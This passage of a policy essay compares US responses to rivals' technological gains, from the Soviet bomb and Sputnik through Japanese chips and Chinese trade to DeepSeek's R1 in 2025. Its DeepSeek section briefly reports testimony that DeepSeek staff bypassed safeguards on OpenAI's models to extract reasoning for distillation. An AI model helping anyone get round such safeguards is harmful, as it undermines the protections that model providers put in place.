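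The United States even undid some of its 1946 restrictions on sharing nuclear information. Three weeks after Sputnik, Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to ask Congress to relax the Atomic Energy Act, and in July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement to share nuclear weapons information. Britain had by then tested its own hydrogen bomb, so there was less left to protect. Still, Sputnik, which Americans attributed to Soviet skill, helped restore the cooperation they had broken off over a Soviet atomic bomb they attributed to spies.

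Respect for Soviet engineers did not calm the arms race, however. In November 1957, a government committee led by Rowan Gaither told Eisenhower that the United States would soon be dangerously exposed to Soviet missiles, and recommended tens of billions of dollars in extra spending. Eisenhower refused most of it, partly because U-2 spy flights gave him reason to doubt the danger. He could not say so publicly without revealing the flights. Journalists and Democratic politicians claimed that a "missile gap" was opening, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

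The missile gap was in America's favour, as Washington learned in 1961. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this episode as their example. After the Soviets reached orbit first, people found it easy to believe that they were also building hundreds of missiles. Recognising a rival's skill can lead people to exaggerate its strength. In December 1957 the United States offered its European allies medium-range missiles, some of which went to Turkey and later became an issue in the Cuban missile crisis.

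### The scientists' talks at Geneva

Meanwhile, the two governments began working together on a shared danger, the fallout from nuclear tests. It had worried people around the world since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. After Sputnik, Eisenhower began to listen more to scientists outside the weapons laboratories. One was Rabi, who had joined Fermi in proposing a pledge in 1949. In late October 1957, Rabi urged the president to seek an end to testing, partly because this would preserve American advantages in warheads. Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed him.

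The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, and Eisenhower proposed that experts first study whether anyone could detect violations. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They concluded that about 180 control posts, on land and on ships, could detect explosions down to around five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviets also stopped testing, and to negotiate a permanent ban.

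The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing by early November 1958, and none tested again until the Soviet Union did in September 1961. Negotiations for a test ban ran into trouble over verification. New American data suggested that experts had been too optimistic about telling small underground explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union resisted the number of inspections the United States wanted. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easiest to detect, but did not ban underground tests.

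Fear of fallout did more to produce the moratorium than crediting Soviet scientists did, and Stalin, who was alive during the earlier debate, had died in 1953. Rabi also wanted to keep an American lead, so the talks were partly a way of competing. But the Geneva meeting depended on each side treating the other's experts as competent, and the talks continued while many Americans thought they were losing.

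### One rival, two responses

The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of how Americans explained each Soviet success. The atomic bomb was a weapon, while Sputnik was a satellite. The Soviets were catching up in 1949 but were first in 1957, so theft was a less plausible explanation for Sputnik, whatever people thought of Soviet character. Truman soon had a war to fight in Korea, while Eisenhower was trying to hold down military spending. Policies also outlasted the explanations people gave for them. When politicians called a Chinese AI model a "Sputnik moment" in 2025, some wanted tighter limits on China's access to technology, though such limits had been a small part of the original response to Sputnik.

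A leader that credits its rival's achievement may still race. The Commission credited Soviet ability in its 1949 memorandum, as Eisenhower did in 1957, and each time the United States built more weapons. The hydrogen-bomb programme began for other reasons, but theft helped turn it from a feasibility study into an all-out effort and made officials more suspicious of allies and their own scientists. After Sputnik, when there was no theft to blame, a larger share of the American response went into schools, universities and civilian research.

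## Japanese chips in the 1980s, and Chinese trade and science since 2018

When Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the 1980s, Americans argued a good deal about whether subsidies were the reason. They had had little reason to argue about this after the Soviet bomb or Sputnik, because the Soviet state paid for nearly all Soviet science. Japan was also an ally that hosted American troops, so the case gives some idea of how a leading country responds when an ally catches up.

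The chips were DRAMs, which hold a computer's data while it works. According to Irwin (1996), in *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry*, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 per cent in 1978 to 20 per cent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 per cent to 75 per cent. Irwin, an economist, worked for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute. The Council doubted the chip makers' case, and so does Irwin.

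### Targeting, dumping and spies

In a 1983 report, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, attributed Japan's gains in chips to subsidies. It claimed that from 1976 to 1982 the Japanese government had given its industry between $507 million and $2 billion in funds, tax breaks and other advantages. The government had also organised the largest companies into joint research and helped keep foreign chips out of Japan. With a protected home market, those companies could build too many factories and sell the surplus chips cheaply abroad. Many American executives called this dumping, which in trade law means selling abroad for less than the price at home or the cost of production.

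Some of this was true. Japan restricted chip imports with quotas until 1975. From 1976 to 1979, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) put $200 million and some interest-free loans into joint laboratories, support that Irwin calls modest. In 1986 the US government spent ten times as much on chip research as Japan's did, though mostly for defence.

Many Americans also suspected theft. In February 1978 Fortune magazine published "The Japanese Spies in the Silicon Valley". Gresser (1980), a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, remembered the article as part of the gloom of the time. In June 1982 the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy IBM's secrets from undercover agents, and Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year. Both companies made DRAMs, but the secrets concerned IBM's large computers, so the case did little to explain Japan's success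 in memory chips.

American chip makers had also complained of copying. In 1981 they asked Washington to stop Japanese firms from copying new chip designs, and in 1984 Congress banned unauthorised copying. The belief that Japan was catching up through theft therefore led to a prosecution and a law against copying, while the big trade measures had other causes. Irwin notes that American firms also spied on one another and sued one another over patents.

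### Better chips

Some of the chip makers' customers instead credited the quality of Japanese chips. In early 1980 Richard Anderson, a Hewlett-Packard executive, told an audience in Washington that the company had found far fewer defects in Japanese DRAMs than in American ones. Most American chip makers ignored the warning for another five years, according to the HP Memory Project's *Thoughts about the Art Fong narrative memoir*. Irwin reports that they heatedly denied the quality gap at first and later admitted it, after buyers had moved long-term contracts to Japan. Hewlett-Packard wanted cheap chips, so it was not neutral in a trade dispute, but misjudging their quality would have cost it money.

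Some American managers already held the efficiency explanation. *Manufacturing*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's (1983) study of the electronics industry, cites an April 1980 seminar on Japanese methods. About 80 per cent of those attending thought Japanese products were better than their own firms'. They had come to learn from Japan, so they were not typical.

A good deal of evidence supported their view. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) reports that in 1986 about 75 per cent of the chips on Japanese production lines worked, against 60 per cent of similar American chips. If a batch cost the same to make in both countries, each working Japanese chip cost a fifth less. From 1978 to 1985 Japanese firms spent about 28 per cent of their sales on plant and equipment, while American firms spent 16 per cent. Many Japanese firms had close ties to a large bank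 and could keep building factories through a recession. When demand recovered in 1977, American firms were short of capacity, and by 1979 Japan had 40 per cent of the market for the newest DRAMs.

### Why the chip makers blamed Tokyo

American trade law gave the association a reason to blame Japanese subsidies. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices, but before the chip dispute it had used the law only against the policies of governments. A complaint that private Japanese companies invested more and made better chips would have failed. Irwin thinks the association blamed the Japanese government partly because the association was preparing a Section 301 case.

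The explanation alone did not persuade the US government. In 1982 the US Trade Representative, William Brock, advised the association not to file a petition because its case looked weak. In June 1985 it filed one with much the same complaint, and Brock's successor took it up within a month. In the meantime, the price of one kind of DRAM had fallen from $31 to $3, and American firms that sold chips had gone from a profit of 14 per cent of sales to a loss of almost 10 per cent. Congress had broadened Section 301 as the association wanted, and the Reagan administration needed to look tough about a growing trade deficit.

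About three-quarters of the revenue American chip firms lost in 1985 was due to weak demand, and the rest to lost market share. Irwin also finds that the industry pressed for help in each recession after Japan entered the market and lost interest in each boom. So the timing of the escalation seems to have depended more on the industry's losses than on changing beliefs about Japan.

Beliefs about why Japan was catching up still mattered inside the government. According to Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who wanted action, the State and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and even the Pentagon blamed poor American management. The same agencies argued against the petition. This fits the factory experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik, in which bad management was the only cause that didn't raise support for import limits. But the State Department also wanted to protect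 the alliance, which gave it a reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame Japan.

Among the chip makers, belief and policy did not match so neatly.

| Who | Main explanation of Japan's success | What they sought or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 1983–85 | Japanese government support and a closed market | More sales in Japan and an end to dumping |
| State, Treasury, Pentagon and National Security Council, 1985 | Poor American management | Opposed trade action |
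| Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor | Better Japanese manufacturing | Lobbied Washington from 1981; his firm sought duties on Japanese chips in 1985 |
| Intel's leaders | Subsidy, cheap capital and a closed market at first, then better manufacturing | Sought the same duties in 1985, and also adopted Japanese methods |

Sporck saw earlier than most of his competitors that Japan's strength lay in its factories, but he still asked for trade protection, since a company that is losing money can want a tariff even if it respects its rival's engineers.

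### Price floors, tariffs and Japanese methods

The two governments settled the case on 30 July 1986. Under the Semiconductor Agreement, Japan promised to stop its firms selling chips in the United States below prices that the Commerce Department calculated for each company, and to monitor prices elsewhere. In a secret letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, up from about 8.5 per cent at the time.

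The US government soon decided that Japan was not keeping its word. In April 1987 Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, the first retaliation of its kind against Japan since the Second World War.

The 1986 semiconductor agreement addressed the effects of Japanese policy but not the causes, and it helped the Japanese firms it was meant to restrain. MITI pressed them to make fewer chips in order to raise prices. They then earned about $1.2 billion in 1988 from a single generation of DRAM, while American computer makers paid more. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, because Japanese firms made about 90 per cent of the memory chips it covered. American firms that had left the DRAM market did not return. The conservative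 Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War* had called the agreement a mistake and urged Washington to give it up, along with the tariffs, if Japan removed real barriers to other goods.

From 1988, the Pentagon tried to strengthen the American chip industry by giving $100 million a year for five years to SEMATECH, a group of American chip makers that worked on manufacturing technology. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel who had lobbied hardest against Japanese practices, became its head. The program doesn't show which belief about Japan's success led to it, because people who blamed subsidies could see it as a response to MITI's laboratories, and people who credited Japanese quality could see it as a way to catch up in manufacturing.

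Intel's factory reform is a clearer case because its managers changed their minds before the reform began. In the 1970s and early 1980s, its leaders put Japanese success down mostly to outside advantages, and they understood the manufacturing gap later than most of their competitors. Losses in 1985 made the gap impossible to ignore. Craig Barrett, the new head of manufacturing, had the company adopt Japanese equipment and procedures, and Intel's engineers developed a method for copying a successful production line exactly from one factory to the next. By the early 1990s, Intel's plants were about as productive as those of its main Japanese competitors. Lécuyer thinks the change was necessary for the company's recovery but not sufficient, since Intel had also left DRAMs for microprocessors, where it faced less competition.

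A company can copy a rival's methods more easily than a government can, so the belief that a rival is catching up because it is more efficient may affect firms more than trade policy. But Intel was also close to bankruptcy, and a financially secure company with the same belief might have changed much less.

The alliance limited what Washington did to Japan. In 1982 the State Department and the National Security Council would not let negotiators hint at retaliation, and a faction in the Pentagon liked buying cheap chips from a friendly country. In June 1987, two months after the tariffs began, Washington lifted some of them ahead of a summit with its allies. It made no general attempt to cut Japan off from American technology, though officials did object when the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy the American chip maker Fairchild, and Fujitsu withdrew. Because Japan was both subsidised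 and an ally, the case cannot show how the United States would have treated a subsidised enemy. It does show that a country can blame a rival's gains on subsidies and punish it for them without doing much to deny it technology.

Irwin also thinks the chip dispute followed the same course as American disputes with Japan over textiles, televisions and cars. Japanese firms entered the market with good products at reasonable prices, American firms called for "fair trade", and Japan eventually limited its exports. If this happened across industries, the loss of market share may have been enough to cause the chip dispute, regardless of why Americans thought Japan was catching up.

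### The same law, applied to China

Washington used Section 301 again three decades later, this time mainly over theft and forced transfer of technology. The government opened the case itself in August 2017. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, reported four findings:

- China made foreign companies hand over technology in exchange for permission to do business, often by requiring a joint venture with a Chinese partner.
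- Its rules stopped foreign companies from licensing their technology on market terms.
- The government directed Chinese companies to buy American firms for their technology.
- It supported intrusions into American computer networks to steal trade secrets.

Only the last is theft in the ordinary sense. The third covers lawful purchases that the state encouraged and often paid for, so the report combined two explanations, theft and subsidy.

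Lighthizer's office estimated the harm at no less than $50 billion a year. In July and August 2018 the United States put 25 per cent tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. China retaliated, and in September Washington added tariffs on another $200 billion of goods. Most of the trade that the United States taxed that year was therefore taxed in response to Chinese retaliation at least as much as Chinese theft. Experiments by Steinberg and Tan suggest that those tariffs also made the Chinese public less willing to trade with foreigners.

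The Trump administration favoured tariffs and would probably have imposed them on Chinese goods even without accusing China of theft. In 2018 it also taxed steel and aluminium from Canada, Japan and the European Union on national security grounds, without accusing them of theft. The accusation may have mattered more for how long the tariffs on Chinese goods lasted, since the Biden administration kept them and raised some.

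The settlement only partly matched the accusation. In January 2020 China promised to protect trade secrets better and to stop forcing companies to transfer technology. It also promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years, but fell far short. Like the 20 per cent target for Japan, the purchases addressed the trade balance and would not have stopped espionage.

### How much of China's rise was theft?

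Many American officials thought that theft explained a great deal of China's growth. An FBI director said that China seemed "determined to steal its way up the economic ladder". Menaldo and Wittstock disagree in *Does Technology Transfer from the US to China harm American firms*. They think China acquired most of the technology lawfully, through licences, imported machines and foreign investment, as earlier industrialising countries had, though they accept that Chinese companies sometimes steal trade secrets and infringe patents. American companies have collected record royalties from China and made large profits there.

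Their argument about know-how is relevant to AI. A thief with the blueprints still has to learn how to use them, and the inventor has no reason to help. Theft can therefore be a slow and expensive way to catch up, and a country that uses stolen technology well must already have capable engineers.

They are less convincing about forced transfer, which they treat as something companies choose to accept in return for access to the Chinese market. A company may gain from this exchange while its country loses. Suppose handing over a technology brings a company $10 million in profit but costs other American firms $15 million in later sales. The company will accept, although the country is $5 million worse off. The company may also feel it has to accept if its competitors are about to. Menaldo and Wittstock also leave open whether the transfers harm national security, which is the main worry about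 AI.

Officials often said Chinese theft cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The figures come from several studies that counted different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Trade Representative, 2018 | At least $50 billion a year | Harm from the Chinese practices in the four findings |
| US International Trade Commission, 2011 | $48.2 billion in 2009, with a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion | Sales, royalties and fees lost to infringement in China |
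| OECD, 2016 | Up to $461 billion in 2013 | World trade in counterfeit and pirated goods, from all countries |
| The accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade | 1 to 3 per cent of US GDP | Theft of trade secrets by anyone |
| Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, 2017 | $225 billion to $600 billion a year | Counterfeits, pirated software and stolen trade secrets, from all countries |

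Reason's *The Mirage of China's I.P. Theft*, an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, criticises several of these. Its best criticism is of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's model starts from a guess at the share of fakes in a category of goods that smugglers often counterfeit. Its researchers first considered 20 per cent, thought that too high, and used 5 per cent with 10 as a ceiling. The total depends heavily on this choice. The goods are also mostly things like trainers, watches and handbags, which are not evidence of how China learned to make advanced technology.

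Reason is less fair when it treats all the large figures as being about fake trainers. Most of the 2017 commission's range is trade-secret theft, estimated at 1 to 3 per cent of US GDP. GDP was about $18 trillion in 2015, so that comes to $180 billion to $540 billion, leaving only $45 billion to $60 billion for everything else. The estimate is weak because PwC and its partner derived the percentages from proxy measures, not known thefts. The percentages also cover thieves everywhere, including Americans who steal from their employers, so it is a mistake to quote the result as China's share.

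Even a perfect estimate of losses from theft would not show how much of China's progress theft explains, because the thief's gain can be much larger or smaller than the victim's loss. A counterfeit handbag costs a fashion house a sale but teaches the counterfeiter little about electronics. A stolen AI model could save a competitor years of work while its owner goes on selling it as before. Judging whether China advanced mainly by theft requires evidence about particular technologies.

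The disputed figures were still politically useful. According to Reason, Lighthizer told the Wall Street Journal that he had wanted to convince people that China was "an existential threat" and thought he had succeeded. By the time of the article, 50 per cent of Americans told Gallup that China was their country's greatest enemy, about four times the share in 2018. The pandemic and events in Hong Kong and around Taiwan also occurred in those years, so it is unclear how much accusations of theft contributed to the change.

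### Scientists under suspicion

The best measurements of how suspicion affects cooperation come from medical research. On 20 August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, asked universities to look for foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. In the same year the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of technology that ran until 2022. By July 2021 the NIH inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Most of the cases involved undeclared foreign support rather than theft. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs.

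Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared two groups of senior life scientists in the United States. One group of 35,140 had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The other group of 78,086 had worked with foreigners in those years but with nobody in China up to 2018. The researchers measured each group's publications and citations in 2015–18 and again in 2019–21.

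The comparison rests on subtracting one change from another. Citations fell in both groups, because other scientists have had less time to cite a recent paper. On a logarithmic scale the fall was 0.87 for scientists without Chinese partners and 0.96 for those with them. The extra 0.09, or about 9 per cent, is the first estimate of the effect. The full model is

Y = β × (ties to China × after 2018) + scientist + year + other terms,

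where Y is the logarithm of a scientist's output in a year. The "scientist" term removes fixed differences between people, the "year" term removes anything that affected everybody alike, and β is what remains for those with Chinese ties after the inquiries began. The other terms allow for earlier productivity and Asian ancestry, which the researchers inferred from surnames.

Scientists with Chinese ties published about 2 per cent fewer papers in the medical database PubMed than a comparison group, and their work received about 10 per cent fewer citations. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The decline was larger in fields with more US–China collaboration, and work with other countries did not make up for it. Overall, the decline was about the same for Asian scientists as for others, but it was larger for Asian scientists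 on papers with NIH or Chinese funding.

The inquiries affected far more people than they targeted. The 214 scientists would be only 0.6 per cent of the group with Chinese ties. Even if all of them had stopped publishing, that would account for roughly a quarter of the fall in citations. Universities without a publicly known case did about as badly as those with one. Most of the twelve scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some thought a paperwork mistake could bring an investigation, so they gave up work the rules still allowed.

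The groups differed from the start, since scientists with Chinese partners had been cited more than three times as much as the others, although the researchers got similar results after reweighting the groups. Citations may have fallen because the research got worse or because colleagues avoided citing it. China's pandemic restrictions may have added to the loss after 2019. The study also measures the combined effect of everything that happened to these scientists after 2018, including the China Initiative and the general mood, so it cannot separate the effect of the belief in theft from that of the policies the belief supported.

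Other, weaker evidence points in the same direction. ABC17 News reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many of whom had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. In a 2023 study cited by R&D World, 65 per cent of researchers worried about working with China. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer such surveys. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* found that the share of NIH-funded papers with a foreign co-author rose from 30.1 per cent in 2014 to 34.1 per cent in 2018, then fell to 31.9 per cent in 2023. These figures cover all foreign countries, so how much of the fall involved China is unknown.

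The main lesson for AI is that a government may struggle to target its suspicion precisely. Washington might want to stop leaks of AI research while allowing joint work on safety, but if safety researchers can't tell which contacts will bring an investigation, many will avoid them all.

### A narrower science agreement

Formal cooperation between the United States and China survived these years in a reduced form. The two countries signed an agreement on science and technology in 1979, when China was rebuilding its universities after the Cultural Revolution, and renewed it about every five years. In 2023 some Republicans in Congress urged the Biden administration to let it lapse because they thought the research helped China's armed forces. The administration extended it for six months at a time until it ran out in August 2024. Lim (2024), a journalist at Fortune, wrote that summer that Washington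 worried about both espionage and giving China a lead in strategic research.

On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a new five-year version. It covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds protections for researchers' safety and data sharing, partly because American scientists had found it harder to work in China.

The negotiators seem to have sorted subjects by how much harm a leak would do, which is roughly what a government should do if it fears theft but still values cooperation. *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* (2026), from the Quincy Institute, which favours a restrained American foreign policy, recommends a similar "smart openness", with strict safeguards around sensitive technology while keeping basic research open. But the new terms don't show that fear of theft caused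 the narrowing. A government that thought Chinese scientists were highly skilled might also refuse to work with them on AI, for fear of helping them pull ahead.

The agreement binds government agencies, so universities can collaborate on subjects outside it. American and Chinese researchers can therefore work together on AI safety, but without the agreement's protections. The life scientists who spoke to Jia and colleagues had often found even permitted work with China too risky.

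## DeepSeek in 2025: one event, three explanations

Until 2025, American disputes over Chinese technology were mostly about trade secrets, tariffs and laboratories, and few people outside the field followed Chinese AI. On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at about 4 per cent of the price. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and that day Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

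Within two weeks, American officials, executives and researchers had attributed the model to copying, smuggled chips, loopholes in the law and brilliant engineering, and most of them had recommended a policy. They were explaining the same company's work from largely the same published facts. The episode resembles the survey experiment that nobody has run, except that these people chose their explanations rather than being assigned them.

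### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in December 2024, and most of the engineering savings are in V3. Its engineers describe them in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The main ones are these:

- V3 has 671 billion weights, but a routing step picks 37 billion of them for each piece of text. The chips do about 6 per cent of the work that using the whole model would take.
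- A model that writes text keeps notes on everything that came before. V3 compresses these notes, so they take up much less memory.
- The engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but quicker to process.
- They scheduled the work so that chips exchange data while they calculate and rarely sit waiting for each other.

The last saving suits Nvidia's H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower data exchange, which Nvidia could at first sell to China. Gregory Allen of CSIS cites this fit as strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, as it said. American university researchers have reproduced some of the results. Allen adds that some of the techniques were new, while American companies had already found others and kept them private.

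The engineers made R1 by teaching V3 to reason by trial and error, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. An early version, R1-Zero, answered each question 16 times, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. Each answer's score was its mark minus the average mark, divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers were right, the average was 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer scored about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then made answers like the right ones more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent.

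This method needs questions with checkable answers, but no examples of another model's reasoning. So DeepSeek could have made a reasoning model without copying OpenAI's. It may still have copied something, because R1 also learned from thousands of worked examples and V3 from a vast amount of text, and either could have included output from OpenAI's models.

### The six-million-dollar figure

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. Training used 2,048 chips, and the main stage lasted about 54 days. The reported hours are believable, since the general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million hours for a model of this size.

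The engineers wrote that the $6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the price of buying chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. Many people nonetheless compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

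Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given ability was falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models, so a model that cost an eighth as much as year-old American ones would not be unusual. Amodei runs a competitor, but others estimated a similar trend. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, estimates that computing needs halve every eight months, or fall nearly threefold a year, before counting better chips.

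DeepSeek's wider stock of chips is less certain. SemiAnalysis estimated it as follows.

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | When China could buy it legally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

If these numbers are right, smugglers must have supplied about a sixth of the chips, and DeepSeek could have bought the rest lawfully. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s, since admitting to them would reveal a breach of American law. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules.

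### Evidence of copying, and the role of the state

Early versions of DeepSeek's models often identified themselves as ChatGPT when users asked what they were. Allen thinks this makes the evidence of distillation "quite strong", but it is weaker than it looks. The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages could learn to give that answer without anyone intending to copy ChatGPT.

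In January, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs of distillation but gave the Financial Times no evidence, Gizmodo reported. In the spring, an OpenAI executive told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards on OpenAI's models to extract the models' reasoning, according to CyberScoop. Others in the industry said DeepSeek staff had used aliases and foreign banking channels to buy dozens of accounts. If so, DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms of service, though lawyers were unsure what remedy OpenAI had. These claims came from competitors, but Mahmood (2026) later told the same committee that independent reporting had corroborated them.

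Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can improve training data, but it cannot make chips exchange data faster or let a company use 6 per cent of a model at a time. So someone could accept every accusation against DeepSeek and still need its engineering to explain V3's low cost.

Ideas can also spread legally. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, including some at OpenAI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks DeepSeek used hints from such conversations to learn which approaches were dead ends. It is debatable whether that counts as copying.

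There is little evidence for the subsidy explanation in this case. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres by mid-2022. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, thinks it unlikely that the state planned the company's rise, in contrast to Huawei's work on chips. Liang said the problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Xi Jinping met him in February 2025, after R1 had made him famous. The state did contribute indirectly, because it runs the universities that trained most of DeepSeek's staff.

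### Who blamed what, and what they wanted

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was the first senior official to attribute DeepSeek's progress to copying. He told Fox News of "substantial evidence" of distillation, though he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Asked whether DeepSeek had stolen intellectual property, he answered "It's possible", according to *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*.

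In April, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further. Its bipartisan report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation and said that the company reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export. That wording includes chips that were legal when DeepSeek bought them. The US government had begun requiring a licence to export the H20 only the day before the report was published, so most of the stock SemiAnalysis described would count as restricted.

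Other commentators gave more credit to DeepSeek's skill. The table shows what six of them concluded.

| Who | What they credited | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sacks | Distillation | Less regulation at home and, later, more sales of American chips |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | Distillation and restricted chips | More export controls, better enforcement, action on risks from Chinese models |
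| Allen, CSIS | Real innovation, helped by loopholes | The same controls, much better enforced |
| Lin and Heim, RAND | Efficiency on an ordinary trend, helped by loopholes | Faster and tighter controls, including on the H20 |
| Amodei | Talented engineers with a fair number of chips | Tighter controls, including on the H20 |
| Brookings | Efficiency that a shortage of chips had forced | Looser controls, more investment at home, light regulation |

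The experiments on envy suggested that people who blame theft would try to deny their rival resources, while people who credit skill would put more effort into their own work. These six do not fit that pattern well. Amodei praised DeepSeek's researchers as smart and curious and wrote that he did not see them as adversaries, yet he wanted to deny China chips. Sacks blamed copying and came to favour selling chips to China.

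Sacks's view can be consistent. Chip controls do little to stop distillation, so someone who thinks distillation was the main cause might want better protection for American models instead. The House committee blamed both kinds of theft, which made it easier to conclude that denying chips would help. These six prominent people are not a representative sample, and each had many other reasons for their view.

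None of the six asked for a joint safety measure with China, although researchers had raised safety concerns about R1. According to Mok, the security company Enkrypt AI found R1 four times as likely as o1 to write malware and other insecure code, and Cisco's researchers worried that DeepSeek had neglected safety to save money. The House committee treated the risks of Chinese models as a further reason for restrictions, but those risks could equally have been a reason for shared testing, since anyone in either country could download R1.

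### One explanation, opposite policies

Brookings and Amodei both published on 29 January, and both were impressed by DeepSeek's engineers. Amodei thought they had not been much shorter of chips than American companies, whereas Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) attributed their efficiency to a shortage and used it to argue for looser controls. It argued that a company that cannot buy more chips has to use the ones it has more efficiently, while American companies with plenty of chips are under no such pressure, and that when China eventually makes its own advanced chips, it will already have the better methods.

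The argument depends on how much the shortage improved efficiency. A company's effective computing power is roughly the number of its chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If controls cut a company's chips to a quarter, they backfire immediately only if they make the company more than four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. That baseline matters because the whole industry was becoming about three times as efficient every year anyway.

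Allen also points out that High-Flyer was obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed, because its business was high-speed trading. He asks how much further ahead China might be if it had been able to buy chips freely. Liang said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results. Lin and Heim argue that if having fewer chips led to better research, start-ups with little computing power would lead the field.

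The controls probably affected which savings DeepSeek pursued. Sebastian Elbaum, quoted in *DeepSeek* (Froman 2025), thinks its engineers programmed their chips at such a low level because they had to work around slow data exchange. That doesn't show the controls made DeepSeek more efficient overall than it would have been with H100s. The longer-term worry at Brookings is harder to dismiss, because methods found during a shortage remain useful after it ends. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips can use them too.

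Amodei claimed that DeepSeek's success made export controls even more important than before, but his own example supports only the claim that they are still as important. In it, a model trained for $1 million solves 20 per cent of coding tasks, one trained for $10 million solves 40 per cent, and one trained for $100 million solves 60 per cent. A country with ten times the computing power of its rival is therefore 20 points ahead. If both countries become twice as efficient, each gains about 6 points and the gap stays at 20. So better methods that everyone shares don't change the value of a lead in chips.

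Amodei had a better reason for export controls. If Chinese engineers are as good as American ones, chips are the main thing still separating the two countries. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and thought that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. Brookings also respected Chinese engineers, but this led it to recommend outrunning them, while Amodei recommended cutting off their supply of chips.

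Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, also in Froman's collection, divided the debate into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers thought DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips, and favoured controls. The hypers thought it had made real innovations and coped with scarcity, so they considered controls a mistake. Doshi's division leaves out people like Amodei and Allen, who thought the innovations were real but still favoured controls. Doshi thought that it was too early to weaken the controls and that the facts might one day justify strengthening them.

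### The "Sputnik moment"

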